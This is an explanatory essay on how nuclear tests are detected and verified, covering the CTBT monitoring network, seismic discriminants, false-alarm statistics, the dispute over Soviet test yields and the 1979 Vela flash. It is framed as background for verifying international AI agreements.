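# Automated Nuclear Test Detection and Its Lessons for Verifying AI Agreements

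## How a nuclear test is told from an earthquake, and the two ways to be wrong

Nuclear test detection means finding nuclear explosions from far away by the shaking, sound and radioactive material they release, and telling them apart from earthquakes, mine blasts and other non-nuclear events. Governments have done this with their own instruments since the early Cold War. Since 2000 they have also had a shared international network, which sends its readings to an office in Vienna. Software there sorts the readings first, and human analysts then correct the results.

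People who want international limits on AI development need some way to check for cheating. Nuclear test monitoring is an obvious precedent because governments have spent more than sixty years using instruments and statistical rules to police a ban, much of it in public. How good a precedent it is depends on what monitors can establish from the instruments and how often they reach the wrong conclusion.

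### Three treaties

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the partial test ban in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force that October. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964), forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground explosions stay legal if no radioactive debris turns up outside the borders of the country responsible. None of the treaty's five short articles covers verification. In practice, the treaty pushed testing underground, as the science writer Timothy Oleson notes in *Beyond the bomb* (2015), and underground explosions are the easiest to confuse with earthquakes.

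The threshold treaty of 1974 bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. It barred underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976 (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*). (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) Each side was to check the other by "national technical means", meaning its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, and promised not to interfere with the other's. The treaty did not cover explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, and it entered into force only in December 1990. Neither side had to hide that it was testing, so the dispute was about how large the tests were.

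The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 drops the threshold and prohibits every nuclear explosion, military or civilian, in every environment and at any size, according to the *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) from the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that prepares and runs the treaty's verification system. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, adds in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five recognised nuclear powers all read this as covering any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. This standard is awkward to verify because every instrument has some size of event below which it records nothing useful, and the ban still applies below that size.

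Thirty years on, the CTBT is still not in force because all 44 states named in its Annex 2 must ratify it first. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history by an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, lists this requirement among the last points of controversy in 1996, because it would endanger the treaty. India was prominent among the states that blocked consensus in the negotiating forum in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

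By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The ratification table in CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan haven't signed. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019) mentions the worry that monitoring might miss small or concealed tests.

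Most states behave as if the ban applied anyway. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017. The legal gap still matters in practice because no state can request an on-site inspection, a visit by an international team to the place of a suspicious event, until the treaty enters into force.

### The monitoring network

The treaty's worldwide network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), is already running. Its full design has 321 stations and 16 radionuclide laboratories in 89 countries. The station counts below come from the CTBTO's annual report. The last column, from its 2025 background document, gives the average share of expected data that certified stations delivered.

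| Station type | What it measures | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data availability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, sent continuously | 50 | 45 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, sent on request | 120 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 | 95.5% (particles), 87.3% (gases) |

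That makes 293 certified stations. Adding the 14 certified laboratories gives 307 of 337 facilities, the figure CTBTO still gave in July 2026 in *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). Another infrasound station, at Palmer Station in Antarctica, was certified on 5 October 2026, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. If nothing else has changed, there are now 55 certified infrasound stations.

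Certification doesn't guarantee that a station is working. All eleven hydroacoustic stations were certified at the end of 2025, but the northern half of the Diego Garcia station, in the Indian Ocean, still needed a ship to repair its undersea cable. It was repaired in 2026, and CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* (2026) describes the result in its headline as the first full hydroacoustic coverage in the network's history.

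Monitoring relies mostly on seismic stations because a nuclear test would most likely be underground. Eleven stations are enough to cover the oceans because sound travels so well in water, especially along a layer about a kilometre down where the hydrophones hang. Each infrasound station spreads between four and fifteen pressure sensors over several square kilometres to detect sound too low for people to hear. Oleson reports that a strong infrasound signal can circle the globe in about 40 hours. Infrasound may be the only one of the three wave-based methods to give a clear signal of an explosion above ground. Radionuclide stations instead pump air through filters and test for the products of nuclear fission.

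### Why explosions and earthquakes send out different waves

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction. An earthquake happens when two blocks of rock, locked together under strain, suddenly slip past each other along a fault. Nearly all the methods described below for telling the two apart rely on this difference.

Rock carries two kinds of wave through its interior. In a compressional wave, or P wave, the rock squeezes and stretches along the direction of travel, as air does when it carries sound. In a shear wave, or S wave, the rock moves from side to side across the direction of travel. P waves are faster and arrive first. A perfectly spherical explosion in uniform rock would make only P waves, while a slipping fault shears the rock and puts much of its energy into S waves. The ratio of P-wave strength to S-wave strength therefore tends to be high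 for explosions and low for earthquakes. Seismologists call a quantity like this a discriminant.

This is only a tendency, because real explosions also make S waves. Some P waves turn into S waves when they cross a boundary between rock types, and the layers above a blast can lift and slam back down, which shakes the ground again. Seismologists have several competing models of how much each process contributes. Because of these S waves, the ratios for explosions and earthquakes overlap, and an event in the overlap could be either.

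The conference abstract *Developing a Predictive Capability for P-to-S Discriminants* says the P-to-S ratio has been a working tool for decades at regional distances (from roughly 200 kilometres out) but is much less certain closer in. The effects of local geology partly average out over a long path, but over a short one, a single patch of unusual rock near the source or the sensor can swing the result. There are also often too few stations around the event to average over many directions. Because a very small event may leave a usable signal only at nearby stations, the ratio has its weakest record for the small events that matter under a ban with no threshold.

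The mb-against-Ms discriminant compares two measures of an event's size. Body-wave magnitude (mb) is measured from P waves that have passed through the Earth, at a period of about one second. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) is measured from slower waves that travel along the surface, at a period of around twenty seconds. An explosion is compact and brief, so it produces mainly short-period waves. A fault slips over a larger area and for longer, so it produces much stronger long-period surface waves. If an earthquake and an explosion have the same mb, the explosion will usually have the smaller Ms, often by about a full unit.

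Magnitudes are logarithms: one unit more means a wave ten times as large (after corrections for distance and period). Subtracting Ms from mb is therefore the same as taking a ratio of two wave sizes,

mb − Ms ≈ log₁₀(P-wave amplitude ÷ surface-wave amplitude) + corrections,

and a full unit of difference is a factor of ten in that ratio. The International Data Centre (IDC), the CTBTO office in Vienna that processes the network's data, builds one of its rules for setting earthquakes aside on this gap. The weakness is again at the small end. The surface waves of a small explosion can sink below the background noise of the Earth, and then there is no Ms to compare.

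Depth is the simplest discriminant, but it can only rule out a test. Nobody can drill deeper than about 12 kilometres, so an event at 50 kilometres is natural. A shallow event could be an explosion or an earthquake, since plenty of earthquakes are shallow. Depth is also hard to measure from far away. A slightly deeper source that went off slightly later produces almost the same arrival times at distant stations, so the estimate may be off by many kilometres.

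### From a detection to proof

Announcements that a network "detected a nuclear test" run together four pieces of work, each with its own way of failing.

Detecting an event means noticing that something happened at all. A signal has to rise above the noise at several stations, and software or an analyst has to link those signals to the same event.

Waves from a seismic event reach stations at different distances at different times, and a computer searches for the place, depth and time of the event that best fit all the arrivals. An error in the location affects later steps, because the distance corrections for both magnitudes depend on it. It would also affect the choice of area for an inspection, which the treaty caps at 1,000 square kilometres.

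The discriminants can identify a seismic event as an explosion, but this does not prove that it was a nuclear test. Mines and quarries set off chemical explosives every day, and these also produce seismic waves typical of an explosion.

Seismic waves from a single event don't ordinarily show whether an explosion was nuclear. Size can come close to showing it, since a chemical explosion of a hundred kilotons is very unlikely, but it doesn't help with a small event. Stronger evidence comes from the radioactive isotopes, such as barium-140 and caesium-137, that fission of uranium or plutonium produces in known proportions. After an explosion in the open air, most of these cling to dust and drift with the wind until a filter catches them. After an underground explosion, the rock traps most of them. The most likely to escape are the noble gases, chiefly xenon, because they don't react with anything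 on the way up. Analysts then use computer models of the weather to trace the gas backwards and check whether it could have come from the suspected place at the suspected time.

Radioactive xenon is about the strongest evidence of a nuclear explosion that remote monitoring can provide, but it can take days or weeks to reach a station, and a well-sealed explosion may leak too little to measure. Nuclear reactors and medical isotope plants also release it, and the CTBTO describes the resulting global background as highly variable, so analysts need grounds for thinking that a detection did not come from one of these sources. Only 26 of the 40 noble gas systems that the treaty calls for were certified at the end of 2025.

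An on-site inspection is supposed to close this gap by looking for radioactive gas in the soil and other traces. Kimball argues that without that option, a very small nuclear explosion might go unnoticed, and that even if the network recorded a suspicious small event, it might be impossible to say with confidence whether it was a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. The CTBTO sends data and analysis to its member states and leaves the verdict to them at every stage.

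### False alarms and missed violations

A verifier can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the verifier mistakes a real but innocent event for a nuclear test. A missed violation is a forbidden explosion that the verifier fails to detect or classes as innocent. The senators who raised concerns in 1999 about undetected cheating were worried about missed violations. False alarms lead to accusations against states that have done nothing wrong, and after enough of them people stop taking new alarms seriously.

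The severity of the false-alarm problem depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of examined events that are violations. People are notoriously bad at estimating this effect, so an example with made-up numbers may help. A verifier examines 10,000 events a year, and one event per decade is a secret nuclear test. An automatic check flags 90 percent of violations and 0.1 percent of innocent events.

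That sounds like an excellent check. Over ten years it will look at about 100,000 events. It has a 90 percent chance of flagging the one violation, and it will also flag about 100 innocent events, or ten a year. The chance that any given flag is a real violation is therefore

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9 percent,

or roughly one in a hundred. A government that made an accusation every time the check fired would be wrong about 99 times out of 100, with an instrument that is right about 99.9 percent of innocent events.

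A second, independent check makes a flag much more reliable, even if its false-alarm rate is higher than the first check's. If it also detects 90 percent of violations, has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and we take a flag seriously only when both checks agree, about one of the 100 innocent events is still flagged. Both checks flag the violation with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A double flag is therefore real with probability 0.81 ÷ 1.81, or about 45 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for a flag from the first check alone. That is high enough to justify an investigation but too low to accuse anybody.

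Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer when applied to odds. The starting odds are about 1 to 100,000. The main check multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900 and the follow-up by 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90, so the final odds are about 0.81 to 1.

The improvement has a price. Requiring agreement nearly doubles the chance of missing the violation, from 10 to 19 percent. A verifier who cares more about missed violations could act when either check fires, and would then drown:

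| Rule | Innocent events flagged per decade | Chance that a flag is real | Chance of missing the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check alone | 100 | 0.9% | 10% |
| Both checks must agree | 1 | 45% | 19% |
| Either check is enough | about 1,100 | 0.09% | 1% |

The real workload is larger than 10,000 events. In 2015 the IDC's director told Oleson that its analysts reviewed roughly 100 to 300 new events on a normal day, or about 36,000 to 110,000 a year. At the main check's false-alarm rate, that would mean between about 36 and just over 100 false alarms a year.

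Base rates also differ from place to place, which helps. Suppose that only ten of the 10,000 yearly events happen near known nuclear test sites, and that any cheater would use one of those sites. Among those ten events the main check raises a false alarm about once a century, and a flag there is real about 90 percent of the time. The instrument hasn't improved at all; the verifier has only brought in outside knowledge about where to look. (The obvious catch is the assumption about where a cheater would go.)

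The 45 percent figure depends on the example's shakiest assumption, that the two checks err independently. The error rates can be multiplied only if an innocent event that fools the main check is no more likely than any other innocent event to fool the follow-up. If the events that fool the main check are unusual, and half of them also fool the follow-up, then both checks wrongly flag 50 innocent events per decade, and the chance that an event flagged by both is a real test drops from 45 percent to 1.6 percent.

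There are good physical reasons to expect this kind of dependence. The P-to-S ratio and the comparison of mb with Ms both come from seismic records of the same event, often from some of the same stations, and an error in the event's location affects both. For a large mine blast, the dependence is almost total. The blast is an explosion, so every check that distinguishes explosions from earthquakes will tend to give the same result, and adding more such checks provides almost no further evidence that it was nuclear.

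Radionuclide evidence is much closer to being independent of seismic evidence, because the quirks of rock that distort seismic waves are unrelated to the medical-isotope releases that can cause radionuclide false alarms. False alarms from the two sources should therefore rarely coincide. Missed violations could coincide more often, because a tester can work against both kinds of evidence at once. Testers ordinarily bury a device deep enough to hold in its gas, and they could also use decoupling (firing the device in a large cavity, which muffles the seismic signal). Earthquakes involve no deception, so a verifier can estimate false-alarm rates from years of innocent events. The 90 percent detection rate has no such record to support it, because it describes how often the checks would catch somebody who is trying to get past them.

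## Estimating Soviet yields under the 150-kiloton limit, 1963 to 1990

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered the United States three on-site inspections a year as part of a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, but the number of inspections became the measure of their disagreement.

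On-site inspectors might settle the cases where seismologists could not tell a test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. Seismic data could not establish how many visits would be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that seismologists could not identify 100 events a year. If inspectors chose among these at random, a hidden test would face a 7 percent chance of a visit under the American quota and 3 percent under the Soviet one. Inspectors would improve those odds by choosing the most suspicious events. Whether the chance was high enough to deter cheating would still depend on how much a government wanted the test and what it stood to lose if caught. Daley treats both quotas as political judgments about how much doubt to accept, much as Nancy Gallagher treats "adequate" verification in general.

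The talks on a full ban failed. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the number of inspections. The treaty that followed in August did not ban underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors.

The threshold treaty of 1974 made the problem look easier, since verifiers only had to measure tests that nobody was hiding. The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with verification. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, then raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary insisted on it. Seismologists thought they could monitor any of the three limits.

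### From a wave to a yield

Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. At each station they measure the largest swing of the P wave in its first few seconds (A, in nanometres) and the time that one cycle takes (T, in seconds). They add a correction C for distance,

mb = log₁₀(A ÷ T) + C,

and average the result over many stations. They then convert the magnitude into a yield Y, in kilotons, with a straight-line formula:

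mb = a + b log₁₀ Y, so Y = 10^((mb − a) ÷ b).

The constants a and b have to come from explosions of known yield. American analysts used US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, because the Soviet Union had announced the yields of only a few of its tests.

A formula calibrated on Nevada tests will overstate the yields of tests at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes this to the rock beneath the two sites. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot, possibly even partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of the P waves that pass through it. The Semipalatinsk site sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits P waves strongly, so the same bomb will produce larger P waves at distant stations if it explodes there.

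The Americans had seen this happen with one of their own tests. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton device called Long Shot on an Alaskan island. Van der Vink and Paine report that the formula based on Nevada tests gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote a published relation for each site:

Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

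Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

For a Soviet explosion with an mb of 6.08, the Semipalatinsk relation gives log₁₀ Y = (6.08 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.17, or about 149 kilotons, just under the limit. The Nevada relation gives (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67, or about 464 kilotons, roughly three times the limit.

Analysts can repair this by subtracting a fixed "bias correction" from the Soviet magnitude before they apply the Nevada formula. The size of the correction matters enormously, because making it a tenth of a unit smaller raises the estimated yield by about a third. For the same explosion:

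| Bias correction subtracted from mb | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 464 kt |
| 0.20 | 263 kt |
| 0.35 | 172 kt |
| 0.40 | 149 kt |
| 0.45 | 129 kt |

Nearly the whole American dispute about Soviet cheating took place inside this table.

### Why more readings could not fix it

Officials usually described the accuracy of seismic estimates as "a factor of two". This means that if a test really is 150 kilotons, 95 out of 100 measurements will fall between 75 and 300. It describes random scatter, and scatter shrinks when analysts combine independent measurements. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

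K^(1 ÷ √n),

so two methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.6 together, and three give 1.5. At the Nevada site, seismologists combined P waves with two measures taken from other kinds of wave. The separate uncertainty factors were 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13, and a weighted average brought the figure down to 1.33.

Adding stations doesn't reduce bias. If analysts apply the Nevada formula to P waves from Kazakhstan, even a thousand stations will give a precise but wrong yield. To find the error, someone has to explode a device of known yield at the site or use a signal that the hot rock doesn't weaken.

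Surface waves are such a signal, since they largely bypass the hot zone. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) estimated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions both from P waves, using the Nevada formula, and from surface waves. The P-wave yields were three to four times as large. A correction of 0.35 made the two sets agree for the Soviet Union's Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya, while 0.45 worked better for Semipalatinsk. Hot rock also slows P waves, so arrival times provide a separate check, and they also implied a correction of about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

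Evernden was not neutral. He had helped demonstrate the bias in 1971 and had been arguing with the government about it ever since. But the physical evidence did not depend on him, and it included measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity in the western United States that were unrelated to Soviet explosions.

### The charge of cheating

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force office that monitors foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the office's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a bias correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel then recommended a correction about half as large as the data supported, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh report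 that the official correction was 0.2, while evidence at the time supported at least 0.40. As the table shows, a correction of 0.2 would make a legal test of 149 kilotons look like one of 263 kilotons.

President Ronald Reagan made the charge publicly in January 1984, when he told Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the yield limit (Reagan Library, 1984). His administration repeated the finding for years.

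According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, those who accused the Soviet Union of cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes, seismologists at Columbia University, used surface waves to calibrate the P-wave formula for the Soviet site. They concluded that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kilotons.

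Yield estimates for what appears to be the same explosion differed by more than a factor of four. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* cites congressional sources who put a test on 14 September at probably around 700 kilotons. The date matches a 1980 Semipalatinsk explosion that Sykes and colleagues estimated at 150 kilotons. The largest Soviet magnitudes after 1976 were about 6.2, which Evernden and Marsh say would mean 600 to 700 kilotons in Nevada. The 700 figure is therefore roughly what an analyst would get by treating the Soviet test as if it had taken place in Nevada.

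The magazine's sources also had non-seismic evidence. Satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had parked their measurement vans about twice as far away as usual, and that the explosion had cracked and sunk the ground more than earlier tests had. This is evidence that the test was unusually large for the site, but weaker evidence that it broke the limit. In the first two years of the treaty, the largest Soviet magnitudes were about 5.8, or roughly 55 kilotons on Evernden and Marsh's formula with their correction of 0.45. A test at the 150-kiloton limit would also have cracked more ground than those tests and given the crews a reason to move their vans.

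That jump was itself an argument that the Soviets had broken the limit. If they had tested right up to it in 1976 and 1977, the bigger explosions that followed must have exceeded it. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that this argument assumes they did test up to the limit in those two years. They might have stayed well below it at first, or later moved their larger tests from Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan. The pattern at the Kazakh site had also looked similar in the two years before the treaty.

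### What Congress's analysts found

The Office of Technology Assessment examined all of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974. With a correction below 0.35, about ten had best estimates above 150 kilotons. When it applied the same method to American tests, about the same number appeared to break the limit. Honest testing near the limit should produce such results, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will appear slightly above it.

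The study also reproduced estimates by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986. Estimates from P waves alone ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 152.7. Including surface waves, where available, lowered the average to 149.7. The agreement between the two averages provides only limited support for the estimates, because the team had chosen its correction of 0.35 to make the P waves fit the surface waves. The argument depends mainly on the surface-wave formula, which was derived from explosions of known yield at many sites around the world.

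According to the study, the official uncertainty of a factor of two was out of date. By combining measurements of different seismic waves, the United States could already estimate the yields of large Soviet tests to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6. Calibrating the test site could reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3, the same as in Nevada.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran some of the first statistical studies of the Soviet tests, and it too concluded that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. This was better evidence of Soviet compliance because Livermore designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious wish to find that the Soviets were complying.

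### The case for caution

The officials who preferred a small correction had a serious argument. Nobody in the United States had independently measured the yield of any weapon test at Semipalatinsk, so every estimate of the bias was indirect. Too large a correction would also have been dangerous because, unlike random scatter, it would have lowered the estimate for every test. If the true bias had been 0.2 and Washington had subtracted 0.4, the Soviets could have tested at about 265 kilotons every time and appeared to be at 150. They knew their own yields, so they could have worked out that the Americans were underestimating them.

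The seismologists didn't fully agree among themselves either. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh found that the largest Soviet tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected that local rock properties or small errors in the curves explained the excess, and argued that the Soviets would gain nothing technically by testing at 175 kilotons rather than 150. These arguments are plausible, but they don't prove that no test exceeded the limit.

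In 1977, the panel guarded against missed violations by building a safety margin into the yield estimate itself. An official who read "263 kilotons" could not tell that part of the number was a safety margin, and the practice steadily produced false accusations. A government that fears missed violations can instead keep the margin out of the estimate and decide to investigate at a lower estimated yield.

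Officials also misused the random uncertainty. A Defense Department witness told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have an actual yield as high as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. Smaller violations are easier to hide, but repeating them makes detection more likely. With a factor-of-two uncertainty and no bias, a 200-kiloton test has about a one-in-five chance of being measured below the limit, and the chance that three such tests would all be measured below it is about one in 100.

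The head of the US arms control agency, William Burns, went further in June 1988. When members of Congress asked why the administration thought a violation likely, he answered that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. This reasoning is backwards, because a reading above the limit is weaker evidence of cheating when the instrument is less accurate.

By then the government's own seismologists had changed their position. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the government raised its official correction several times over the decade as evidence came in. In partly censored testimony in May 1986, Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia, referred to what seems to have been a recent revision. In March 1987 the president still reported a "likely violation".

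### The Joint Verification Experiment

As a remedy, Reagan proposed an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens gives the yield. The administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, the same accuracy that the Office of Technology Assessment expected from seismology at a calibrated site. CORRTEX also needs the tester's full cooperation, so it is useless against a secret test. Gordon (1986) reported in *Arms-Test Curbs Set Off a Dispute* that the CIA and the Energy Department also criticized the administration's tentative plan for monitoring explosions.

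In 1988 the two governments tried out their methods on one explosion at each country's main test site. The American explosion came first, in Nevada, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine collected, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty, giving it an allowance for error that Washington had been denying to Soviet tests. The declaration was probably right, since a reading of 160 kilotons with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 is consistent with a yield anywhere from about 123 to 208 kilotons.

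The second explosion, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September 1988, mattered more for the old dispute. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined its body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes and got 113 kilotons, very close to the measurements made at the site by tracking the shock wave. They used calibration curves that predated the test and so could not have been tuned to fit it. The two relations given earlier give an mb of about 5.99 for a 113-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk. The uncorrected Nevada formula converts that to about 360 kilotons. Even with the 1977 correction of 0.2, the formula gives about 200, so a test well under the 150-kiloton limit would appear to violate it.

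One explosion can calibrate only the rock around it, and the geology varies across the Soviet site. More evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A seismic array in Norway had recorded a strong wave through the Earth's crust from four of these tests, and all four readings fitted the announced yields to within a factor of 1.3. Ringdal (1989) also judged that the Norwegian recordings could give very accurate yields. The four readings would have fitted just as neatly if Moscow had shrunk every published yield by the same proportion, but the independent on-site measurement of 1988 makes that much harder to believe. Russia announced further yield information in the early 1990s, and *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a re-analysis by seismologists, found that it fits a modern formula for the site remarkably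 well.

### Science or politics

Scientific evidence established the size of the Soviet tests closely enough to rule out the claims of 300 or 700 kilotons. The main evidence for the bias was available in the 1970s, and the 1988 experiment confirmed it using a method the administration had chosen. The accusation that Soviet tests exceeded the limit lasted as long as it did for political reasons.

From the start, the treaty's protocol required each side to hand over the yields of two past tests for every geologically distinct testing area, which would have done much to determine the correction. The treaty gave neither side a way to check the other's figures, so sceptics could fairly have objected. The exchange was due only on ratification, and senators held back from ratifying partly because they doubted the yield estimates. Carter hadn't pushed for ratification because he wanted a complete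 test ban instead. The two sides finally exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years late.

Van der Vink and Paine think opponents of a complete test ban deliberately prolonged the argument about the 150-kiloton limit to keep a full ban from being discussed. Both men had a stake in this. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But their best evidence came from someone on the other side, Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post on arms control. He wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded the limitations of CORRTEX as "virtues", because time spent on it slowed the push for a full ban. His account doesn't show that every official who doubted the seismologists was acting in bad faith, but it does explain why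 better seismology did so little to change the official finding.

In February 1990 George Bush's administration dropped the word "likely" and reported only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, with new protocols for on-site measurement. The treaty entered into force in December, after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test on 24 October.

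## Disputed alarms: the 1979 satellite flash and the 1997 Kara Sea earthquake

In the dispute over Soviet yields, everyone agreed that the explosions had happened. In September 1979, American officials had to work out whether a flash of light over the southern ocean came from a nuclear explosion at all. Scientists who worked on the question still disagree.

### The double flash

The United States launched its Vela satellites between 1963 and 1970 to look for the above-ground explosions that the partial test ban outlawed. Vela 6911 carried two light sensors called bhangmeters. Each used a silicon photodiode and began recording when incoming light was bright enough and brightening fast enough.

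A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice, as Wright and De Geer explain in their 2017 reanalysis, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*. The fireball brightens as it grows, then dims as its surface cools. The shock wave around it is opaque at this stage and hides the hotter gas inside. As the shock wave spreads and cools, it turns transparent and lets out the light from that gas. This second flash lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99 percent of the radiated energy. Bigger explosions go through the cycle more slowly, so the timing gives an estimate of the yield.

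At 00:53 UTC on 22 September 1979, both sensors on Vela 6911 recorded a double flash. The light was dimmest after about 5 milliseconds and peaked again at about 53, which fits a yield of one or two kilotons. The satellite was about 110,000 kilometres up and could not locate the flash within its field of view. Two other working Velas and two missile-warning satellites with similar sensors recorded nothing. That is only weak evidence against an explosion, because the flash may have been outside their view or under thick cloud.

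Before the 1979 flash, Vela 6911 had recorded at least 12 nuclear explosions. Lightning, cosmic rays and other harmless causes had also set off the fleet's sensors hundreds of thousands of times. Analysts could explain nearly all of these signals, but about a hundred, known as the "zoo", remained unexplained. Most of the technical argument is about whether the 1979 flash was a nuclear explosion or another zoo event.

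### The Ruina panel

Three scientists reviewed the signal for the CIA in the following weeks and found it consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. One of them, the physicist and weapon designer Richard Garwin, wrote that he would bet two to one on an explosion. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) includes his letter and other declassified records. According to *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr's report on a 2019 meeting of surviving participants, the CIA itself put the probability at 90 percent or more.

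Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, then appointed a panel of eight scientists, including Garwin, under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT. The panel reached a preliminary view by January 1980 and finished its report that May. It said it could not calculate the odds, but the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion".

One member told a journalist that the panel had started at four to one in favour of an explosion and ended at four to one against. Under Bayes' rule, this shift implies that the members judged what they had learned to be 16 times as likely without an explosion as with one. *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion* (Press, 1980), a memo to the head of the CIA, gives three reasons for the panel's conclusion: nothing persuasive corroborated the flash, some earlier non-nuclear signals had shared features with nuclear ones, and the signal contained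 discrepancies.

The most important discrepancy was between the two sensors. They sat about 30 centimetres apart and differed in sensitivity, but for a distant light source, each reading on one should always correspond to a particular reading on the other. Plotting one sensor's readings against the other's should therefore produce a narrow line for a real explosion. The first flash of 1979 followed the same line as the 12 known explosions, but the second flash deviated from it.

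A light source close to the satellite could do that, because the two sensors would see it from noticeably different angles. The panel suggested, without working out the details, that a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which glinted in the sun as it drifted past.

### What was wrong with the meteoroid

Scientists at the weapons laboratories and their contractors explained the mismatch differently. Sunlight reflected from the Earth also reached the sensors. The electronics cancelled out this background light, but stopped doing so when something triggered a recording. Vela 6911 turned once every 64 seconds, so the background light would drift during a recording and add to the signal.

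This drift was normal. The two sensors' curves also separate in the Vela record of a French four-kiloton test in July 1974, starting at about 100 milliseconds. The 1979 curves separated earlier, but technicians who tested Vela 6911 after the event found that its drift sometimes started after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2. The panel had cut off its 12 comparison curves where the drift began, so its plot could not show whether real explosions produced the same mismatch.

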